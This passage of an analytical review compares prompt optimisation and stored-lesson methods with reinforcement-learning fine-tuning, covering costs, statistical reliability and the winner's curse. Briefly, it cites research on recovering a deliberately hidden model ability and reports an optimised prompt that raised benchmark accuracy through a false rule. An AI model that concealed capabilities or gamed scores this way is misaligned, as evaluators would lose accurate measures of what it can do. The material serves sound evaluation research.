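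Methods differ in how they split their tokens between learning and testing. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens on AppWorld for GEPA and for a light version of ACE that went through 90 practice tasks once. ACE used 39.3 million input tokens to learn and 58.6 million on 160 test tasks. GEPA used 204.1 million to learn, two thirds of them to score candidate prompts on its selection tasks, and 27.0 million on the test.

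ACE is cheaper to train but more expensive to use, because the agent reads a long playbook at every step. The playbook more than doubled the input per test task, from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Caching offsets much of the added cost. In a trial with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's servers had already processed 91.8% of the input, which cut the bill for input tokens by 82.6%.

### What the $18 leaves out

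The $18 covers only the cost of adding lessons. It excludes what DeepSeek had already paid to train the model and the work other researchers had done to collect the practice problems and the answers on which most of the gain depended. It also excludes the salaries of the people who designed the method and whatever they spent on versions that didn't work. The computing costs of such trials can be modest, though. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports a cost of around $800 for 141 optimisation runs and 24 baseline tests.

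Someone who copies a published method avoids most of this cost. Tencent has released its code, and anyone can rent the model by the token. The user still has to find practice tasks and a reliable way to mark the attempts. Marking is easy for competition maths, where every answer is a whole number, but much harder for work whose results take weeks or a laboratory to check.

### Newer models and harder tasks

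AIME no longer measures the frontier well, because the best models get nearly everything right. GPT-4.1 Mini is an old model, but researchers still experiment on it. For example, *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) used it to carry out the tasks in its main tests of a refinement to GEPA. The results so far therefore don't show whether the strongest current models gain as much.

On any fixed test, gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes GEPA runs with the small model Qwen3.5-4B that gained about 19 points on sorting questions by type. They gained nothing on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the model already scored 95%. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found little benefit on tasks that models already did very well. To allow for this, one can divide the gain by the room that was left:

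normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before).

By this measure, Training-Free GRPO with the code tool closed 13.5% of the gap on AIME 2024 and 16.8% on AIME 2025. ACE closed about 30% of the gap on AppWorld and 41% on finance.

Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, tested two current models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the older gpt-oss-120b as agents on machine-learning research. The models had 100 attempts at each of ten data-science competitions on MLE-Bench, and 50 attempts at speeding up each of 50 pieces of GPU code on KernelBench. The agent kept a library of lessons from its earlier attempts at a task, but started each new task with an empty library.

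Having a library of lessons improved results by an average of 2.1% in relative terms. Managing the library, by deleting unused lessons, merging similar ones or turning the best into standing rules, added another 5.1% for gpt-oss-120b but only about 2% for each of the GPT-6 models. The stronger models also looked up lessons less often. GPT-6 Sol looked up roughly one lesson every two attempts, compared with six or seven per attempt for gpt-oss-120b.

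Higher starting scores explain much of the apparent decline in gains as models improve. On MLE-Bench, where 100 marks the threshold for a gold medal, gpt-oss-120b started at 70.5, Luna at 86.1 and Sol at 93.2. Deleting unused lessons closed 11%, 11% and 13% of the remaining gap to 100, respectively. KernelBench has no such threshold, and gains there declined less steeply, with deletion improving the average speed-up by 6.8%, 5.5% and 4.6%.

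Another change to the context helped more. Tam and colleagues gave the agent a short digest of every past attempt, with the option to open the full record, instead of only its most recent attempts. This improved Luna's KernelBench result by 19.2% and Sol's by 8.3%.

Strong models also gain a lot on tasks whose rules can't be known in advance. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times in a row. Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 out of 100 with no memory between games, and between 45.3 and 51.3 with four of the five memory methods. With the fifth, which saves workflows only from successful games, it averaged 37.8.

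One of the four successful methods leaves the full record of earlier games in the context, and it scored 48.2. With Kimi K3, full records did at least as well on average as every method that distils lessons or rewrites the prompt. Some of the apparent benefit of good lessons may therefore come from having any memory of earlier games.

The same study gives some evidence that better models learn more from practice. In agent software that let models review earlier feedback when they chose, GPT-6 Astra improved by 23.8 points between its early and late games, Claude Opus 5.5 by 23.0, and GPT-5 Mini by 9.2.

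The gains from instructions written by human experts show no clear decline as models get stronger either. On SkillsBench, Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, and expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The combination that scored highest without skills, which used GPT-5.5, gained 15.8 points, close to the average. The one that scored lowest, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1. Cybersecurity was among the areas that benefited most, rising from 29.5% to 48.4%. Unlike lessons that models write for themselves, these skills took expert labour to write, but copying them takes almost no effort.

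Other comparisons of large and small models have produced mixed results. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that skills helped smaller models more within the Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini families. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) found that size didn't reliably predict how much a model gained from model-written skills.

Which model gained more from ACE depended on how it was used. On AppWorld's standard tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 started at an average of 53.3% and GPT-5.1 at 54.2%. Practising beforehand with correct answers raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average by about 17 points and GPT-5.1's by only 6. When ACE also updated the playbook during the test, without correct answers, GPT-5.1 gained more, at 11.6 points against 8.3 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

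Task difficulty may matter more than model size. *SkillNet* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4, and found that skills helped more reliably on hard tasks than on easy ones, many of which the models could solve unaided. *Stargazer* (2026), in which agents fitted physical models to astronomical data, suggests the opposite for tasks well beyond a model's reach. Lessons drawn from Claude Opus 4.6's successes raised pass rates on easy tasks by up to 28.3 points, mostly by helping the agents finish before their budget ran out. On the hardest tasks, every model's score for matching the true solution stayed below 33%.

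Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the least encouraging recent result in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*. They ran ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet on three open models, including Qwen3.8-27B, in AppWorld and in simulations of online shopping and household chores. Success averaged 54.1% without a playbook and 55.5% with one, but the effects of individual playbooks varied widely. One raised success from 74.9% to 97.5%, and another lowered it by 69.6 points.

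Pham and colleagues then randomly switched groups of lessons on and off during extra practice tasks, kept the groups that helped, and used whichever version did best in a further trial. Average success rose to 66.9%. When the agent judged for itself which lessons to keep, the average was 53.8%, slightly worse than with no playbook. The same self-written notes could therefore produce much larger gains, but finding those gains took more practice and measurement than the original methods include.

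## How do these methods compare with reinforcement-learning fine-tuning?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is the natural baseline for stored lessons and rewritten prompts. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a paper from Tencent, reports that lessons produced for $18 outperformed training runs that cost $10,000 or more. The scores support this, but most of the difference comes from the two methods starting with different models.

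### $18 of lessons against $10,000 of training

The $10,000 figure comes from ReTool, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to run code while it solves maths problems. The Tencent researchers repeated ReTool's training on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They needed about 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI processor), which they priced at $0.50 each. They also listed three other trained versions of the same model. These are the Mean@32 scores, in percent, all with a code tool:

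| Starting model | Method | Cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | ReTool | about $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AFM | about $10,000 | 29.6 → 66.7 | 23.1 → 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SimpleTIR | about $20,000 | 29.6 → 59.9 | 23.1 → 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ZeroTIR | about $20,000 | 29.6 → 56.7 | 23.1 → 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Training-Free GRPO | about $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
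| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Training-Free GRPO | about $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus has about 21 times as many weights as the trained models, and it beat all four even without the lessons. On the 2024 problems, it led ReTool by 13.0 points without the lessons and by 15.7 with them. With neither the code tool nor the lessons, it still scored slightly higher than ReTool on both exams.

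Someone who wants the best maths solver for the least money should probably rent the larger model, as the Tencent researchers recommend. But their results are weak evidence about how prompting compares with training. A direct test would apply reinforcement learning to DeepSeek, but they consider fine-tuning such large models prohibitively expensive.

The two 32-billion-parameter models make a better comparison because they started with almost the same score on AIME 2024. Training with ReTool raised the score by 37.4 points, at about $270 per point. Prompting with Training-Free GRPO raised it by 4.4 points, at about $0.90 per point. Prompting was far cheaper per point, but training produced more than eight times the total gain.

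Further gains probably wouldn't stay at $0.90 per point. A library has to fit in the context, and longer searches don't always find better prompts, as the experiments with forgetful agents showed. The methods were also tested on different models. Qwen3-32B is newer than Qwen2.5-32B, and the researchers ran it with its built-in reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on would probably have raised its score far more than the lessons did, at no training cost.

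### GEPA and GRPO on the same model

Agrawal and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They applied GEPA and GRPO to the same small model, Qwen3 8B, on the same six benchmarks. GRPO had a fixed budget of 24,000 practice attempts on each. The scores are in percent:

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that span several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
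| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (obeying precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.62 points on average, compared with 3.68 for GRPO. GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks, and GRPO scored higher on AIME, 38% to 32%. That gap is less than two problems out of 30, so it could easily be due to chance, as could GEPA's lead of less than a point on LiveBench-Math.

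Most of GEPA's advantage over GRPO comes from the two search tasks, HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, the methods nearly tied, with average gains of 5.2 points for GEPA and 4.5 for GRPO. GEPA also received more information from each attempt on the search tasks, because the grader's comments listed the documents that the system still had to find, while GRPO learned only from the score. The ability to use such comments is a strength of GEPA, but many tasks don't have a grader that can write them.

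The "up to 35x fewer rollouts" in the paper's summary is GEPA's best case. On IFBench, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts, compared with GRPO's 24,000, but it used 3,593 attempts in total before the search ended. GRPO also finished IFBench below its starting score, so the 35-fold figure compares GEPA with a failed training run. Across all six benchmarks, GEPA averaged 3,936 attempts, about a sixth as many as GRPO.

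If anything, the sixfold figure slightly understates GEPA's advantage. GEPA's count includes the attempts used to compare candidate prompts on the selection set, which make up most of the total. GRPO's count of 24,000 covers only training attempts, not the regular checks on its own validation set.

### Was the GRPO baseline strong enough?

GRPO's result depends on how long it trains and how well someone tunes it. Agrawal and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. They tuned three training settings by hand, trying several values for each. Each run had 500 steps, with 48 attempts per step. The training code accumulated its calculations over 20 steps before each change to the weights. If those 20 steps are counted the same way as the 500, the weights changed only about 25 times per run.

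To check whether LoRA was limiting GRPO, Agrawal and colleagues also used GRPO to train all the model's weights. GEPA kept a similar lead, which makes LoRA a less likely explanation for it. But they ran this check on only one task, a simplified version of HoVer, and it doesn't show whether GRPO would have caught up in a much longer run.

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, trained the same model for much longer. Agrawal is one of the study's three joint lead authors, so this isn't a rival group's attempt to discredit GEPA. One of the tasks, CodeIO, is to predict what a Python function will return. Another, HoVer-hard, is to write a search query that finds the articles needed to check a difficult claim. The scores are percentages averaged over four attempts per problem:

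| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as GEPA on both tasks, even though GEPA used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, to rewrite the prompts.

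The amount of training probably explains much of the reversal. Each step used 256 attempts, so the CodeIO run had used about 280,000 by the point of comparison, almost 12 times GRPO's budget in the earlier study. The tasks also differ, so the two studies don't isolate the effect of budget. Together they suggest that GEPA learns more from the first few thousand attempts, but that reinforcement learning overtakes it when given hundreds of thousands.

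*Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (Ye and Yu, 2026) also found a large advantage for training. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a basic agent succeeded on 12.8% of tasks. Reflexion, which gives the agent written notes on its past failures, raised this to 21.8%, while GRPO with LoRA reached 57.8%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the three success rates were 11.3%, 21.9% and 56.2%. Reflexion is much simpler than GEPA or ACE, so these gaps probably overstate the advantage of training over the best prompt-level methods.

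*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) attributes such disagreements to what each method can express, how efficiently it searches and how much information its feedback contains. A method may do well with few attempts because its feedback is richer, and reinforcement learning may win because it finds behaviour that the prompt search happened to miss. The review also cites work by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive with GRPO, although GRPO did better on some tasks. A ratio such as "35 times" is therefore unlikely to hold across tasks.

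### New skills and better use of old ones

A prompt can raise a score partly by correcting the format of the answers. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to output only its final answer, to give exact values instead of decimals, and to label multiple-choice answers the way the answer key does. Some of the gain therefore came from answers that had previously been wrong only in format. The average output also shrank by about a third, from 1,104 tokens to 727.

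A prompt also helps only to the extent that the model follows it. Tiwari and colleagues ran their maths experiments on a version of Qwen3 8B that was weaker at following instructions. Combined training raised its score from 20.0% to 47.2% with the original prompt, and changing the prompt added almost nothing. On CodeIO and HoVer-hard, where the starting model followed instructions better, changes to both the weights and the prompt contributed.

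A different weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can't learn from a task the model never solves, because every advantage is then zero. Tiwari and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which 25 paths lead from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. The small model Qwen3-4B solved none of 50 puzzles in 16 tries each. With reinforcement learning alone, its score stayed near zero for about 250 steps.

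When GEPA also rewrote the prompt, progress began after about 50 steps. The feedback showed where each path went wrong, so GEPA could learn even from attempts that scored 0. With its early prompts, the model solved only a few puzzles, but those successes gave reinforcement learning a reward signal to train on. A prompt can therefore elicit a skill that training alone would take much longer to reach, even if most of the improvement then comes from training.

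Weights can also hold more than a prompt. Written lessons take up context on every attempt, and the model has to find and apply the relevant ones each time. Training can build in a behaviour so that the model needs no instructions for it. However, a written lesson is easier to inspect, correct or delete than a change spread over billions of weights.

### Access and transfer

The biggest practical advantage of prompting is that it doesn't require access to the model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, for a total of $86 across all six benchmarks.

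Fine-tuning can also damage abilities outside the training domain. After training on maths, ReTool scored 18.3% on the web-search benchmark WebWalkerQA, compared with 31.9% for Qwen2.5-32B without that training. The Tencent researchers contrast this with their prompted DeepSeek, which did well on both maths and web search.

DeepSeek's results don't test transfer, however, because the researchers gave it one library for maths and another for web search. A fair test would have used the maths library for web search. The results do show that an operator can swap one library for another and keep the same model. Removing the library also restores the original model exactly. With fine-tuning, an operator can keep a separate trained model for each domain, but has to store and run all of them.

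Not every trained model loses as much as ReTool. MiroThinker, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for web research, scored 53.6% on WebWalkerQA and 43.5% on AIME 2024. The researchers point out that the AIME score is well below ReTool's, but MiroThinker never specialised in maths. Its score is still higher than the 29.1% they measured for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off, so there is no sign that the web training hurt its maths.

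Training on one task can also make it harder to learn the next. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on HoVer-hard after reinforcement learning on maths, its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. A model that had learned maths through alternating prompt and weight updates learned HoVer-hard almost as well as a fresh model. The effect was much milder after physics training, with final scores of 19.9% after reinforcement learning and 24.2% after alternating updates.

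### When does training pay for itself?

A trained 32-billion-weight model costs more to create than a library of lessons, but it can be cheaper to run. The Tencent researchers estimate $0.005 per AIME problem for ReTool and $0.02 for DeepSeek with its lessons. Training recovers its extra cost after N problems, where

N = (training cost − learning cost) / (prompted cost per problem − trained cost per problem)

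N = ($10,000 − $18) / ($0.02 − $0.005) ≈ 665,000.

The $0.005 figure holds if four GPUs, at $0.50 an hour each, solve 400 problems an hour. At that rate, 665,000 problems take about 69 days non-stop. If demand is only 200 problems an hour, the GPUs still cost $2 an hour, so each problem costs $0.01 and the break-even point rises to about a million problems. At 100 problems an hour or fewer, the trained model is no cheaper to run than the prompted one, so it never recovers its training cost.

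The result is just as sensitive to GPU prices. At $1 an hour, training ReTool costs $20,000 and running it costs $0.01 per problem, so the break-even point is about two million problems. At $2 an hour, ReTool costs as much per problem as DeepSeek, so there is no break-even point. The calculation also does not account for quality, and the prompted DeepSeek solves more of the problems.

A company with a large, steady stream of similar tasks might reach these volumes, but an evaluator almost certainly won't. Running 60 AIME problems 32 times each takes 1,920 attempts, about 0.3% of the 665,000. For a single evaluation, prompting will nearly always be the cheaper way to raise a score, but it may miss much of what training would bring out.

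### Combining the two

Several methods published in 2026 update the prompt and the weights together. Tiwari and colleagues call theirs Fast-Slow Training because the prompt can change after a few attempts, while the weights change gradually.

Every six training steps, GEPA searches for prompts that suit the current version of the model and keeps the best four or eight. The model then attempts each training problem under all of these prompts. Reinforcement learning compares the attempts as one group, so an attempt can get a positive advantage because its prompt led to a better approach. The weights are then updated to make the successful attempts more likely.

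Fast-Slow Training beat reinforcement learning alone by 2.3 points on CodeIO and 3.2 on HoVer-hard. It also matched reinforcement learning's best score on these tasks with about half as many attempts, including those GEPA used. On maths, it needed 16% fewer. The calls to GPT-5.2 for rewriting prompts cost less than $10 per training run, but each training step took up to twice as long.

The gain depends on alternating GEPA with reinforcement learning. When GEPA optimised the prompt only once, before reinforcement learning, the final scores were about the same as with reinforcement learning alone, even when GEPA had a larger budget. The model seems to have learned during training whatever the fixed prompt had contributed. When the two methods alternated, GEPA could keep adjusting the prompt to the mistakes the model was making at that stage of training.

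Ye and Yu's method, JERP, keeps a list of rules alongside a model in training. After each group of eight attempts, GRPO updates the weights, and a separate frozen model compares the attempts with earlier successes and adds, edits, merges or re-ranks the rules. JERP reached 61.5% on AlfWorld and 64.1% on WebShop, 3.7 and 7.9 points above GRPO alone. The gains were largest on chores with many steps, but JERP scored below GRPO on two of the six types of chore. When Ye and Yu stopped updating the rules early in training, later progress slowed.

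Models trained with Fast-Slow Training or JERP still use their prompt or rules after training. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses written reflections only during training. The model attempts a task, reads the feedback, writes down what to change and tries again. Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts and the reflection. If the second attempt succeeds, further training teaches the model to produce that answer without seeing the reflection, so the finished model needs no extra context.

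Shi and colleagues compared training with reflections to standard reinforcement learning, giving both the same number of task attempts. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle whose rules the model had to discover, Qwen3-4B scored 0.87 out of 1 with reflections and 0.06 without. Another small model, Olmo-3-7B, scored only 0.20 with reflections and 0.04 without. The benefit was also smaller on HotpotQA, at no more than 11 points. They suggest that reflection helps most when rewards are rare and the model has to work out how its environment behaves.

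### Fine-tuning as elicitation

In principle, a tester who can change both the prompt and the weights can always do at least as well as one who can change only the prompt, because they can leave the weights alone. In practice, a training run can fail, as GRPO's did on IFBench. But a tester who changes only the prompt could miss much of the possible gain. On both CodeIO and HoVer-hard, GEPA alone achieved just over a third of the gain that Tiwari and colleagues got by combining the methods.

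Some of the remaining gain may be new skill from training rather than ability the original model already had. *The Elicitation Game* gives clearer evidence on this point, because the researchers had hidden an ability themselves and fine-tuning recovered it better than prompting did. A prompt-level gain therefore shows that the original score was too low, but not how much higher it could go.

Fine-tuned models still need good prompts. After reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard, Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA on the trained model, and its score on a separate test rose from 16.4% to 19.3%. The prompt mattered far more for a model trained together with its prompt. On CodeIO, their model of this kind scored 43.1% with its own prompt and 25.1% without it. A tester with only the weights and a plain prompt would therefore have measured little more than the original model's 22.8%.

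## Which gains hold up, and which are noise or side effects?

Each Mean@32 score on AIME is an average over 960 attempts, 32 on each of 30 problems. Scores can still differ by a couple of points by chance, and some of the gains from stored lessons are no bigger than that.

### How much could be chance?

Let p₁ be the score without lessons and p₂ the score with them, both as fractions. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard error of the gain (the typical size of its chance error) would be

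SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 960].

DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with the code tool went from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. The standard error calculated from those two scores is 2.1 points, so the 5.4-point gain is 2.6 standard errors. Without the tool, the gain on the same exam was 1.1 points with a standard error of 2.3, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

The formula gives an upper limit on this kind of noise because problems differ in difficulty. A problem that the model always or never solves adds no randomness. If the model always solved 20 of the 30 problems and never solved the other 10, it would score 66.7% every time.

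*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* gives no error bars for its AIME scores, but the same calculation works for all ten gains:

| Model and set-up | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, no tools | 4.0 points (1.9 SE) | 1.1 points (0.5 SE) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, code tool | 2.7 points (1.5 SE) | 5.4 points (2.6 SE) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, code tool | 2.1 points (1.0 SE) | 1.4 points (0.6 SE) |
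| Qwen3-32B, code tool | 4.4 points (2.1 SE) | 5.9 points (3.1 SE) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code tool | 1.4 points (0.9 SE) | 1.8 points (1.3 SE) |

Researchers usually want a gain of at least two standard errors before they rule out chance, and only three of the ten gains are that large. But all ten are positive, which is some evidence against chance. Each of the five rows comes from a separate library, and if a library were as likely to hurt as to help, all five would help only one time in 32.

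### Thirty problems and a single learning run

These standard errors cover only the randomness in the attempts, so they measure uncertainty about whether a particular library helps with these 30 problems. An evaluator would rather know whether it helps with problems of this kind in general, and for that the number of problems matters more than the number of attempts.

Suppose the lessons raised the success rate from 10% to 91% on two problems and did nothing for the other 28. The average gain would be 5.4 points, but the next exam might contain four such problems or none. The gains on the 30 problems would have a standard deviation of about 20 points. Dividing by √30 gives a standard error of 3.7 points, even with unlimited attempts at each problem. Adding the noise from the attempts brings it to about 4, so the 5.4-point gain is well under two standard errors. If every problem had improved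 by about the same amount, the uncertainty from the choice of problems would be small. The averages alone don't show which case occurred.

The learning is also random, so a second run would have produced different attempts and different lessons, but the Tencent researchers report one library per set-up. The main model's scores on both exams rose after each of the three edits to its library, which is mildly reassuring, but all three edits came from the same run.

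Repeating a prompt search can give very different results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, an optimiser called COPRO searched three times for a better prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The scores of the three resulting prompts had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, compared with 0.6 for three tests of the original prompt. Pham and colleagues found much larger differences between playbooks.

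Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Three studies measured GPT-4.1 Mini on AIME 2025 before optimising its prompt. Agrawal and colleagues reported 49.3%, *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reported 40.0%, and *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reported 53.3%. This 13.3-point spread is larger than GEPA's gain on the exam in either study that tested it. Chen's GEPA prompt scored 48.0%, slightly below what Agrawal and colleagues got with an unoptimised prompt. A gain is therefore meaningful only against a baseline that the same researchers measured with the same settings.

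### Questions won and lost

The Tencent researchers ran their web-search ablations on 51 WebWalkerQA questions. With the full method, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus rose from 66.7% to 68.6%, or from 34 correct answers to 35. It got 33 right using lessons it wrote without practising, and 34 using lessons it wrote after practising without access to the correct answers. All four results are within two questions of each other, which is too close to rank the methods. QwQ-32B's drop of one question is also too small to be informative.

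A comparison of this size has a standard error of about 9 points. Detecting a real 2-point difference at two standard errors would take roughly 4,400 questions, each attempted once with lessons and once without.

Checking which answers changed is a more sensitive test. Mitra and Mahmud count recoveries, where a wrong answer becomes right, and regressions, where a right answer becomes wrong. If a new prompt made no real difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a recovery or a regression, and the gap between the two counts would typically be about the square root of the number of changed answers.

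On IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini had 12 recoveries and 2 regressions. The gap of 10 is well above the standard deviation expected from chance (√14, or about 3.7), so that gain is probably real. On AIME 2025, the same model had three recoveries and four regressions, even though its score on the problems used to choose the prompt had risen by 6.2 points. On a 49-question legal test about hearsay, it had seven recoveries and six regressions, so 13 answers changed but the score rose by only one question.

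In five of the study's nine comparisons, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net gain or loss. Some of those changes are random, since running the same prompt twice also changes some answers. But the average score can also rise while the model fails some tasks it used to get right.

### Why the winning prompt disappoints

Most prompt optimisers try many prompts and keep the one that scores best on a selection set. On average, that score overstates how well the prompt really works, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse, because picking the top score favours lucky prompts as well as good ones.

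Chen's search on AIME tried 20 prompts on the same 15 problems. GPT-4.1 Mini's best prompt scored 80.0% on those problems and 48.0% on the test. Luck could explain most of the difference. If all 20 prompts had a true success rate of 48% and independent results, the best of them would still score about 72% on average. On IFBench, the winning prompt's score fell from 96.7% on the problems used to choose it to 51.5% on the test. A longer search can widen this gap. On LiveBench-Math, a larger search budget raised the score on the problems used to choose the prompt but lowered the test score.

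The remedy is to measure the gain on a test set that was not used in the search. In Mitra and Mahmud's 17 runs that ended with a new prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the selection set and 5.2 on the test set, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. An evaluator who tries several libraries on the test set and reports only the best result reintroduces the bias.

### When prompt optimisation fails

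*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisation methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, running each method three times per task. Of the 72 resulting prompts, 49% scored below the unoptimised prompt.

Whether the methods helped depended on the task and the model. With Haiku, all six helped on average on HelpSteer2, where the model rates answers against a rubric and returns its ratings as structured data (JSON). The best method raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. Haiku could already produce JSON but wrote ordinary prose unless told otherwise. On the other three tasks, which accept free-form text, no method gained more than 1.1 points on average. With Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods helped on HelpSteer2.

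Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest first running a $5 check, in which one writes 10 to 20 prompts and continues to a full search only if the best beats the original by more than 2 points on 20 fresh questions. This check is also subject to the winner's curse. With right-or-wrong marking, each of the 20 questions is worth 5 points, so a prompt passes if it gets just one more right than the original, and the luckiest of 20 prompts would nearly always do that. The problem would be smaller for tasks with finer-grained scores.

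Part of the trouble is that the methods in that study had 20 practice questions, too few to tell good prompts from lucky ones. *MAGE* (2026) reports that with 30 practice examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every reflection-based optimiser it tested. But *p1* (2026) points out that more questions don't always help. A prompt that helps on one question may hurt on another, so most prompts end up with similar averages on a large and varied set. Optimisation works better when the questions are alike.

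Gong and Wen (2026) studied individual edits in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. Their main dataset has 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from optimisation runs with five models on 11 benchmarks. They tested 60 combinations of prompt feature and task type and found 11 significant results at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three. Two of the 11 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, as did two results from a separate set of 15 tests on particular phrases.

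On tasks that involve working through a sequence, prompt edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with results 6.2 points better than other edits. Edits that added redundant information were associated with results 6.0 points worse. Reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with a 10.3-point disadvantage on maths, and requests for brevity with an 8.3-point disadvantage on logic.

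These results don't prove that the edits caused the changes. An optimiser may add reminders when a prompt is already doing badly, and Gong and Wen could only partly adjust for this. The maths benchmarks also started at an average of 97%, so scores had far more room to fall than to rise.

The chess benchmark repeated every search three times, which makes its results more reliable. Across 141 runs, six optimisers searched for a better one-line instruction for each of eight models, and the researchers tested the resulting instructions on 559 new puzzles. Four models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Of the 43 comparisons in which the prompt had changed, 14 showed significant gains. Chance would produce about two, so most of these gains are probably real.

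The biggest gain took Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3% to 33.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna didn't improve with any optimiser, and one that added worked examples cut its score from 31.7% to 23.2%. The real gains were also narrow. Flash Lite's best prompt made five of the seven other models perform worse. When the three strongest models with significant gains played against the chess engine Stockfish, the optimised prompts did not significantly improve the average quality of their moves.

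### Higher scores from false instructions

A gain can pass every statistical check and still come from a prompt that gives bad advice. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a prompt that did very well on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is lying. The prompt told the model that the puzzles always have definitive answers, but in some of them a character's honesty is impossible to determine and the right answer is "unknown".

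The false rule raised the score because "unknown" is rarely correct and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave that answer too often. The rule came from a mistake by a second copy of the model, which was acting as a critic. The critic marked an answer of three unknowns wrong and classed all three characters as honest, although one of them was indeterminate. The optimiser turned this into a general ban on answering "unknown". Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight parts separately and found that the part containing the ban had a clear effect on accuracy.

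Reporting accuracy separately for puzzles with and without a definite answer would expose the trick. The same prompt would lower the score on a benchmark with more puzzles that have no definite answer.

Melcer and colleagues also gave optimisers wrong answers to learn from and found no significant drop in test scores on any of three benchmarks. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from general advice about format and persistence, which doesn't depend on the answers. This seems to conflict with the AIME ablations, where practice without correct answers lost most of the gain. But the methods and tasks differ, and the AIME result comes from a single run. Melcer and colleagues ran each of these set-ups either 5 or 30 times, which was still only enough to detect large effects reliably. Their experiments used about $42,500 worth of tokens, so testing whether these methods work can be expensive.

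### Other explanations for a gain

A higher test score may come from the method itself or from something that tends to change along with it. Each possible source needs its own control:

| Possible source of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| The method's way of learning | Run a simpler search with the same budget |
| A better output format | Put the same format instructions in the original prompt |
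| More tokens per answer | Compare scores at equal cost, with an output limit that cuts off neither prompt |
| Leakage of test problems or answers | Search the prompt and practice data for test items, and use a newer test |

Chen applied the simpler-search control to GEPA. In this control, a model repeatedly writes a prompt from a few random practice examples, and the search tests each prompt and keeps the best so far, without examining failed attempts. On six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, the simple search and GEPA both averaged 61.1%, up from 50.2%, and the simple search used 55% fewer attempts. GEPA scored higher on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, and the simple search on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer.

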